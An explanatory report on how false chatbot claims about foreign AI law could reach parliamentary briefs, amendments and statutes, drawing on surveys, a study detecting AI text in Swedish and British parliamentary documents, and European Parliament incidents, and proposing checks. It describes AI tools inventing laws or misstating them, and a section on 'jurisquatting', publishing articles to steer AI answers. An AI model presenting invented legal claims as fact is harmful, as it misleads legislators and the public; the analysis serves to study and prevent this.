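Suppose a legislator's aide asks a chatbot which countries require companies to report serious AI incidents, and the answer includes "South Korea already requires this by law." That was false in August 2026, when Schwab and colleagues found such a rule only in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector. The aide could easily believe the claim, because South Korea does have a binding AI law.

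The claim would have to get through four steps to affect the law in two places:

| Step | What happens to the claim | Evidence that this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Model answer to staff brief | The aide copies it without checking | Documented for other false claims |
| Brief to committee | A legislator uses it to support an amendment | Documented in the European Parliament for laws that don't exist |
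| Committee to statute | The legislature passes the bill, partly because of the claim | Inference |
| One legislature to another | A second legislature copies the rule or repeats the claim | Inference from the way governments borrow from each other |

### How much parliaments use AI

Preliminary survey data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, show that 88 percent of parliaments use AI (*Implementing AI in parliaments*, 2026). But "using AI" can mean transcribing speeches, which poses little risk to a legal comparison. The previous edition of the survey, *World e-Parliament Report 2024*, had responses from 115 parliaments or chambers.

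COSAC, a conference of the parliamentary committees that handle EU affairs, surveyed 36 parliaments and chambers in early 2026 for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. Of these, 27 had adopted AI tools, four were considering it and five had no plans to. Of the 30 that answered a question about what the tools were for, 18 chose drafting or summarizing documents, 16 research, 14 translation and five the analysis of legislative proposals.

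The survey put drafting and summarizing in one category, so it can't show how many parliaments use AI to write legal text. It also covers only tools that the institutions have adopted. IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) reports that staff and members also use commercial chatbots informally, before any rules are in place. In the European Parliament, about 2,100 people, or roughly 20 percent of staff, use AI every day, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* (July 2026).

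The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, but the announcement doesn't show how much of any later law AI wrote or who checked it. According to Hariri and Ho, one US state has claimed that it used AI to eliminate a third of its code. The claim doesn't specify how much of that work lawyers reviewed, and it concerns the state's own law, not foreign law. Hariri and Ho, who were working with a state on the same kind of project, concluded that the models they tested could help with preliminary research but were far less accurate than promoters of automatic simplification had promised.

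### Chatbot text in Swedish motions and British statements

Surveys of institutions miss politicians' own use of LLMs. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, tried to measure that use by studying motions, which are proposals by members of Sweden's parliament, and written statements to the British parliament, which mostly come from ministers.

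For each country, the researchers took 1,400 texts from before the chatbot era. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarized each one, and a model then wrote a new version from the summary. Gemini wrote all of the Swedish versions and half of the British ones, and GPT-5 mini wrote the rest. A program then learned to give positive weights to words and word pairs more common in the AI versions, and negative weights to those more common in the originals. It labels a text AI-written if the total is zero or more.

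The researchers ran the program on 13,565 Swedish motions and 4,209 British statements from 2021 onward:

| Texts | What the program labeled AI-written | Before ChatGPT | Latest period, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish motions | The text as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Swedish motions | At least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| British statements | The text as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| British statements | At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |

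The "before ChatGPT" column shows how often the program wrongly flags text as AI-written. If that rate hasn't changed, about 8.5 percent of the latest Swedish motions and 13 percent of the latest British statements contained an AI-written paragraph. *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) puts the Swedish total at around 300 motions in the last parliamentary year.

These estimates could be too high or too low. People may have picked up phrases from chatbots, which would increase false alarms, and the program may miss text from models it wasn't trained on. The researchers also left out Swedish motions shorter than 2,000 characters, more than half of the total, so the rate for all motions could be different.

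None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and read every text that contained one.

The study shows that chatbot text regularly gets into parliamentary documents without a label. That text isn't necessarily false, and the politician may have asked the chatbot only to improve the wording. Checking the legal claims in the 300 or so flagged Swedish motions, and in a similar number of unflagged ones, would show whether the flagged motions contain more errors.

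### False claims in the European Parliament

The clearest evidence of false claims getting into draft legislation comes from the European Parliament. In July 2026, several committee chairs complained that members (MEPs) and their assistants were relying on AI to write amendments. According to The Next Web, the signs included a surge in amendments needing translation and occasional references to laws that don't exist.

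The problem was still there in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, reports that officials were worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments. The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, said an AI tool had given an MEP wrong legal advice that the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove.

Translators have come across references to nonexistent laws in texts by MEPs, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur quoted in *AI & Law Stuff* (Charlotin, 2026). Checking the law wasn't their job, but a translator may need to look up a law's official title in another language, and an invented law doesn't have one.

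The translators would probably not have caught the sentence about South Korea, because it names a real country with a real AI law and translates easily into all 24 official languages. The errors they did catch are therefore weak evidence of how many subtler ones reached a committee.

No one has published a count of false claims in MEPs' amendments, and the reports don't describe any that became law. They do show that a false claim can reach an official draft, and that correcting it can take far longer than producing it. Fifty claims like the one Chiocchetti described would take up 100 working days of lawyers' time.

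### What reviewers notice

Readers usually can't tell that a chatbot wrote a brief. Suvanto and colleagues cite several studies in which people recognized AI-written text with 50 to 55 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. In another study they cite, people correctly identified 67 percent of human texts but only 32 percent of AI texts. A reviewer can find out that a sentence is false without knowing who wrote it, but a committee clerk with 40 briefs to read can't use writing style to choose which ones to check.

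Officials also seem much more likely to find errors when that is their task than when they are approving a document. South Africa's Cabinet approved two policy papers before anyone reported the false references in them. When British officials checked AI summaries of asylum interviews, they judged that more than a fifth failed. The documents and methods differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and the British checkers may have missed errors too.

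Several rounds of review may also provide less protection than they seem to. If three reviewers check independently and each catches half of the errors that reach them, one in eight errors gets through. But if the second and third reviewers trust the first, half get through. A claim in a committee paper looks as if somebody has already checked it, so later reviewers have less reason to check it again.

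Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. An experiment could measure it for this task by giving legislative researchers a brief on five countries that contains the false claim about South Korea. Half would be told that a chatbot wrote the brief, and the other half that a colleague did. Comparing the share of each group that caught the error, and the time they spent looking, would show whether labeling a brief as AI-written makes people more careful. A third group, told to find the source of every claim, would show how much a specific instruction helps.

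### From a bill to a statute

Legislators have already passed a law without knowing that AI wrote it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor later revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance dealt with a local matter, so the case doesn't show that an error about foreign law could reach a statute in the same way.

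None of the cases described so far involves an enacted law with an AI error about foreign law, but that is not good evidence that no such law exists. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI errors in official or quasi-official documents, but any such collection can include only errors that somebody noticed.

Searching the laws themselves for such errors would find very little, because statutes rarely mention other countries' law. The claim about South Korea would more likely appear in a speech, a committee report or the memorandum that explains the bill. The statute would contain a legally valid reporting duty and no false sentences, even if legislators had passed the duty because they mistakenly believed that South Korea had one.

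Proving that the claim made a difference would require evidence that legislators relied on it, not just that it appeared in a brief, and some reason to think they would otherwise have voted differently. A bill on incident reporting usually has other reasons behind it, such as an accident in the legislators' own country or pressure from the EU. If the claim about South Korea was one of six arguments for the bill, legislators might have voted the same way without it.

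A false claim can also prevent a law. An aide who reads that no other country requires incident reporting may advise against proposing it, leaving no bill for anyone to examine. Omissions are hard to notice in a model's answer, so errors could prevent laws at least as often as they end up in them, but these cases would be much harder to find.

### When another legislature copies the rule

Legislators often borrow from other jurisdictions. US state legislators copy bills from each other and from interest groups, and South African officials used a translated Chilean document as background for their AI policy.

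A second legislature could pass the error on in two ways. It could copy the reporting duty, which began with a false claim but no longer depends on it and might be a good idea anyway. Or it could repeat the claim itself and cite the first legislature's committee report, an official source that would make the mistake harder to recognize.

AI search tools could speed up the second process. The German parliament, the Bundestag, has been building one called SENTRA for the reports of its research service, which produces more than 1,000 a year. Albin (2026) expected a prototype in April 2026. Such a tool can save researchers from repeating colleagues' work, and expert reports are a better source than the open web. But if a report misdescribes a foreign law or has become out of date, the tool could return it for years.

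No study has traced an AI error from one legislature's papers into another's, so this step remains an inference. Researchers could search parliamentary papers for distinctive false claims, such as the name of an invented law, and compare the papers' dates. A false description of a real law would be harder to trace, because two legislatures can make the same mistake independently if they ask the same model.

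### Filling a gap so that AI tools repeat it

So far the errors have been accidental, but Charlotin argues that someone could influence AI answers on purpose. On a new legal question with little published commentary, a single accessible article can supply much of what an AI tool finds. Charlotin uses the term "jurisquatting" for trying to be the first to publish such an article.

Charlotin's example is the French budget. The government may have to adopt it by ordinance, which has never happened, and it is unclear whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council could review the ordinance. Most of the scholarly debate is in journals behind paywalls, but the well-known constitutional lawyer Denys de Béchillon wrote a free blog post arguing that the Council of State has jurisdiction.

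Through Harvey, a legal AI product, Charlotin asked a model, which answered that the Council of State was competent and relied mainly on that post. Some models noted that the question was still open, especially when Charlotin asked in French, but they also relied heavily on the post. In most attempts, the models cited a second blog post that reached the opposite conclusion, but they rarely used it for more than background.

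This was one question, and Charlotin doesn't report how many attempts there were or how often each answer came up. Nothing suggests that de Béchillon wrote the post to influence AI tools. Charlotin notes that an honest contribution and an attempt at manipulation can look the same, and suggests telling them apart by considering whether the author has an interest in the outcome, whether the post appeared before the debate began, and how much authority the author has.

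AI systems' answers about smaller countries' AI laws could be easier to manipulate than their answers about the French constitution, because there may be almost no English commentary on those laws. A company that wants to avoid a reporting duty could publish a clear English guide that describes a binding rule as voluntary. A trade association could do the same in several countries. Governments can also influence the answers, and Charlotin notes that models trained to prefer authoritative sources may give extra weight to official explanatory notes.

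Reading the official text would show that a guide misstates a clear rule, but it wouldn't settle a question like the French one, where the text can be read either way. In that case, a brief should report that lawyers disagree, and an aide can ask the model for the best argument on each side and who made it.

Researchers could test how strong the effect is without misleading the public. They could build a closed collection of legal documents, ask several models an open question, then add one confident article and ask again. They could then repeat the test with two or three opposing articles to see how many it takes to cancel out the first.

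### Checks before the claim leaves the office

The claim is easiest to stop when the aide asks the question. Asking about one jurisdiction at a time would probably have prevented the one-sided comparison of Egypt and India. In a small test, asking about fewer states at once made the LexisNexis survey tool more accurate.

The extra queries cost very little, but the ten answers may use different definitions of an incident. The aide should give the model the same definition each time and make the comparison after reading all ten.

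Next, the brief should quote the sentence that creates the duty and link to the official text. For South Korea, the aide would look for a sentence in the AI Basic Act that requires companies to report incidents and wouldn't find one. If the model quoted a sentence from the financial guidelines instead, the aide could see the mistake from the document's title.

This check catches far more errors than confirming that a law exists, because nearly all the bad citations in the Colombian study pointed to real provisions. Confirming that a law exists is easier, and software could do it. According to COSAC, the Italian Senate has a program called Linkoln that recognizes references to legislation. A parliament could use something similar to flag references that match no known law, but someone would still have to read the provisions cited in the rest.

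If an aide needs half an hour to find and read the relevant provision in each of ten countries, checking adds five hours to a brief that the model wrote in a minute. That is still quick for a ten-country comparison. Checking takes longer if the official text is only in Korean. A machine translation is usually good enough to show whether a duty exists, but it is less reliable for the duty's exact scope.

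The aide should then look up the instrument's status in the official register and write the date of the check next to it. This would catch most bills mistakenly described as law. But registers can be misleading too, as the page for Canada's lapsed AI bill was. A second model can't replace this check, because gaps in its records can make it miss outdated sources, as happened in the test with internet standards.

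### Lawyers and disclosure

A local lawyer can catch errors that these checks would miss, such as a brief calling a guideline voluntary when companies treat it as compulsory. How much this review improves accuracy is unknown, because the mapping of 20 jurisdictions didn't report how many errors its outside experts corrected.

Asking a lawyer in each country is also the most expensive check. Few legislatures could afford lawyers in ten countries for every brief, and the European Parliament's lawyers spent two days on one piece of bad advice. It makes more sense to ask a lawyer only about the claims that the case for a bill depends on. For example, if a brief wrongly lists a reporting duty in South Korea's Act and a committee wants to copy it, a lawyer in Seoul could correct the error in one email.

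Disclosing that AI helped to write a brief shows reviewers where to look for errors, but doesn't correct them. It also gives voters a way to hold legislators responsible, which is why the European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, supports it. The Parliament's staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but MEPs don't have to. New guidelines are due soon, based on openness about AI use, keeping sensitive files out of public tools and checking all work before it goes out. According to Stanciuc, making them binding on MEPs may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure.

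A disclosure rule would be hard to enforce. When run on single paragraphs, Suvanto and colleagues' program wrongly flagged about one in a hundred of the older Swedish motions as AI-written, which is a lot if each flag leads to an accusation against a politician. A stricter setting brought false alarms close to zero and still classified about 94 percent of the motions, but someone who edits the chatbot's text heavily enough could still evade detection. A disclosure label would also become less useful as more people use AI, since a reviewer learns nothing from a label that is on every document. Stating which claims a person has checked against the official text would be more helpful.

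The European Parliament is also building its own platform, the EPGenAI Hub. Some of its models run on the Parliament's own systems, which protects confidential drafts. But it also offers outside services such as ChatGPT and Claude, and nothing about the platform suggests its answers on foreign law will be more accurate than those of the public versions.

Training could help, but it often leaves out the members of parliament who sign the amendments. In COSAC's survey, 25 of the 36 parliaments and chambers had trained their staff on AI, but only seven of those had also trained members.

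### The case for using AI anyway

A legislature that banned chatbots would still make mistakes when comparing countries' laws. Government lawyers left valid provisions out of their tables of unemployment law, and law professors flagged their colleagues' answers as harmful to students more often than they flagged the models' answers. A brief written with AI should be judged against the one the same staff would have written without it in the time available.

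Without AI, a small parliament may have no comparison at all. A research office with three people and no one who reads Korean won't normally study South Korea's AI law. It might copy the best-known foreign law, probably the EU's, and never learn that other countries had chosen something simpler. Even an AI draft with mistakes can help if it tells the staff which five laws to look at.

Malta's parliament, which serves one of the EU's smallest populations, was one of only two in COSAC's survey that used AI to track EU legislation, and one of five that used it to analyze legislative proposals. Of the 33 parliaments and chambers that answered a question about benefits, 24 reported saving time on drafting or research, while six, including Malta's, reported better access to legislative information.

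These are the institutions' own impressions. Denmark's parliament said it didn't yet know the benefits because its tools were too new, and the French Senate was still evaluating its tools. In the same survey, 26 of 33 named accuracy or reliability as a main risk. The Czech lower house reported "serious concerns about the reliability of the responses obtained".

Time saved on drafting also isn't necessarily spent on checking. If an MEP can produce ten amendments in the time that one used to take, the committee's lawyers have less time for each. AI can help process amendments too, and both French chambers already use it to sort them. The Italian Senate does the same, but it warned COSAC that people could use AI to obstruct procedure.

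The argument about small legislatures is strongest when they study large jurisdictions. Models can probably describe the EU AI Act well enough to give a small country's staff a useful first draft. They may do much worse on the law of a neighboring country of the same size, whose experience might be more relevant. That country's officials may be able to answer the question, many of them in one phone call.

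A trial could show whether AI improves these briefs overall. Legislative researchers would have two days to answer the same question about five countries, with half the researchers using a chatbot and half working without one. Lawyers from the five countries would then grade the briefs without knowing which had been written with a chatbot, counting missing laws as well as false claims. Including researchers from both large and small parliaments would show whether the benefit is greater where staff have the least help.
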